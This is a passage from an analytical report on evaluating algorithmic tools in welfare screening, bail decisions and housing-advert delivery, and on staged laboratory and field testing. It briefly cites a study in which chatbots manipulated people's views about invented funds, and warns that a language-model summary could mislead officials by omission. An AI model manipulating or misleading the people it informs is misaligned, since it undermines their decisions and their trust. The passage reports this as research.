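The city tested the model carefully, running it on 11 months of recent applications and having experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at finding applications worth investigating.

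The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias by nationality had reversed. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

According to the project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of performance deserves more weight because it rests on published counts for each group. The two accounts of bias are closer than they seem. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, told reporters that the city could not "definitely"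 say that the model was not discriminating.

The mix of cases used for training explains part of the poor performance. More than half of those past cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model catches 75% of the applications with problems and wrongly flags 25% of the sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications have problems, the model makes 375 correct flags and 125 wrong ones, so a quarter of its flags are wrong. If only 7% have problems, the same model makes about 53 correct flags and 233 wrong ones, so more than four-fifths are wrong. Amsterdam could have flagged fewer people by raising the score that triggered an investigation. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly straightforward explanation for the reversed bias.

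Chance may have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That gap of 2.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so there might be no real difference. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, women would still be wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, but the gap would be just outside its margin of error. A pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but can't rule out a small one.

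The result also depends on the measure. In the first model's test, a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with about 40% of those on Dutch applicants. By that measure, Dutch applicants fared worse even before the city changed the model. When groups really differ in how often their applications have problems, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. Reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and others, a gap the city had not set out to measure.

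The journalists checked all this without seeing any applicant's record. They sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, as far as its reporters know. The arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the city could have returned false totals. The journalists saw no sign of this, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. A commitment to the data before the tests arrived would have made later changes to the data detectable.

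Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023 and returned to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased. The live result was a good reason not to expand Smart Check, but it was weak evidence that the caseworkers were fairer. The model had replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Randomly assigning half of the applications to each would have allowed a comparison.

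### Judges with and without risk scores

In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases, chosen at random. Imai and colleagues believe it was the first randomised trial in real courtrooms to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Because the judge, the court and the arrested people were all real, the researchers did not have to assume that volunteers would behave like them.

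Measuring whether the advice improved the decisions took an extra step. Demanding cash bail is an unnecessary burden if the person would have stayed out of trouble after release on a signed promise. But nobody can observe what that person would have done. Banks have the same problem, because they learn whether borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. Ben-Michael and colleagues get round it with a simple identity:

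people who would stay out of trouble = those correctly released + those unnecessarily given cash bail

Random assignment means that, apart from chance, both groups have the same share of people who would not be arrested again if released. Suppose that share is 75%. If 55% of people are correctly released without the advice and 58% with it, the share unnecessarily given cash bail must have fallen from 20% to 17%. The researchers can observe the 55% and the 58%, because those people were released and not arrested again. They therefore know that unnecessary bail fell by three percentage points, even though they can't observe the 75%, the 20% or the 17%.

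The method assumes that the recommendation affects an arrested person only through the judge's decision. If the judge told the person about a high risk score and this changed their behaviour, the calculation would be wrong. The method also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the next, so the researchers used only first arrests.

By this method, the recommendations did not significantly reduce mistakes about who would be arrested for a new crime, either overall or for men, women, white people and non-white people separately. Following the formula alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The same was true of Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers gave the same information. They estimated that the best policy would have been to show the recommendation only in certain high-risk cases, but that this would have reduced mistakes by only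 one percentage point.

The trial is strong evidence about that court and that formula. Its results come from interim data on about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They count a decision as right or wrong based on what the person would do if released on a promise, which leaves out other things a judge might properly consider. The formula produced only scores and a recommendation. A language model that writes half a page about Ms Hale could influence an official much more, or mislead them by leaving something out.

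*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, similarly concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It also finds that researchers know little about how responses vary across judges and working conditions. The courts differ in almost every respect from the setting of the DeepMind manipulation study, in which chatbots changed many people's minds about invented funds. The modest effects in court therefore don't refute the laboratory results, even though that study alone might have suggested larger ones.

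### Meta's housing adverts

A regulator can measure live decisions directly, so it need not assume that results from one setting hold in another. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that the software that decides who sees housing adverts on its platforms discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required the company to build a system to reduce such disparities, report on it every four months, and have an outside reviewer verify each report.

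The reports compare two groups for each advert. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen adverts of any kind on Meta's platforms. The *actual audience* is the part of that group to whom Meta showed the housing advert. The *variance* is the difference in make-up between the two groups. If women account for 50% of the eligible audience and 43% of the actual audience, the variance for sex is 7%. The calculation gives more weight to people who see more adverts. *Coverage* is the share of adverts whose variance is within a set limit, either 5% or 10%.

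The reviewer was the consultancy Guidehouse. The results below come from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) for May to August 2024 and cover adverts that Meta had shown at least 300 times.

| Characteristic | Variance allowed | Required coverage | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
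| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

These targets were harder to meet than the first ones. The settlement required 80.6% coverage for sex at the 10% level in the first report, and Guidehouse verified 87.6%. The margins were sometimes narrow. In another period, Guidehouse verified 81.3% coverage for race at the 10% level, against a target of 80.1%.

These are real adverts shown to real people, so there is no need to show that a test set resembles them. Readers still have to trust the totals that Meta supplied for each advert, because Guidehouse used them to recalculate every coverage figure. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but the match wouldn't reveal errors in the totals.

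Guidehouse repeated the calculations and also tested Meta's method on artificial data, finding that the sampling of eligible users was consistent with random selection. For some real adverts, the samples were smaller than Meta had requested. Guidehouse calculated the most that these smaller samples and the adverts' missing data could have inflated coverage, and found that it was less than the margin by which Meta had passed. Other reviewers could usefully calculate such a limit, because it is more informative than a vague warning about data quality.

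Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Guidehouse found that the results depend on how confident an estimate must be to count, though it considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable. The measure also covers only adverts Meta has recognised as housing adverts. Meta had to report samples of the housing adverts its detection missed, but it collected those samples itself.

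The arrangement was stronger than New York's bias audits under Local Law 144, which had no pass mark. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the government could object to the choice, and a dispute over access to data could go to court. But the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that the settlement would end on 27 June 2026, so these reports provide no assurance about adverts shown after that date.

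Meeting the targets does not mean that housing was fairly allocated. At the 5% level, 36% of the adverts still exceeded the permitted variance for race. An advertiser could also choose an unrepresentative audience, and Meta could match that audience perfectly. The measure covers only who sees the advert, not who gets a viewing or a tenancy. A regulator that wanted a similar check on the benefit office would do better to measure payments, because they are what claimants need.

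### The case for the laboratory

Despite these gaps, researchers can learn some things only in a laboratory. They can give two people the same claim and change one sentence of the summary, so that any difference beyond chance comes from that sentence. Researchers rarely have such control in a working office, where claims differ, officials talk to one another, and those who are supposed to work without AI may paste a file into a chatbot anyway. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this last problem among the main threats to trials of AI.

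Laboratories also allow researchers to study harmful influence without harming anyone's claim. No ethics board should let a researcher test whether threats work by frightening officials into refusing real tenants. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, criticise laboratory tests for neglecting how people really use AI, but they would still measure high-stakes risks through carefully designed substitute tasks. These tasks have to preserve whatever makes the real situation dangerous. A test for the benefit office might use experienced officials, a realistic workload and a reward for speed, but with invented claimants and no letters sent.

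The strongest reason to use laboratory tests despite their limits is that field trials take too long. Imai and colleagues first published results from the Wisconsin trial in 2020, and in 2025 Ben-Michael and colleagues were still analysing interim data. That delay was acceptable for a fixed formula, but a provider might replace a language model several times in five years, and a council can't let each version make bad decisions until a field trial is finished. In a laboratory, researchers can test a new version in days and plant rare errors that would take years to appear in ordinary work.

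Amsterdam's early tests gave a useful warning by exposing the first model's bias against non-Dutch applicants before it had affected anyone. The problem came only when the city treated a good test result as a reliable forecast.

The benefit office should therefore stop and investigate if a laboratory result is bad, and go on only to a small live trial if it is good. It could first test its own officials on invented claims, using the exact version it plans to install. Next, it could run the model on incoming claims without showing anyone the summaries, which would reveal whether real claims differ from the test ones. It would show officials a random half of the summaries only after both of these steps. Before each stage, the regulator should set the result that would stop the process, because a council that has already paid for the system will be tempted to explain away a bad result.
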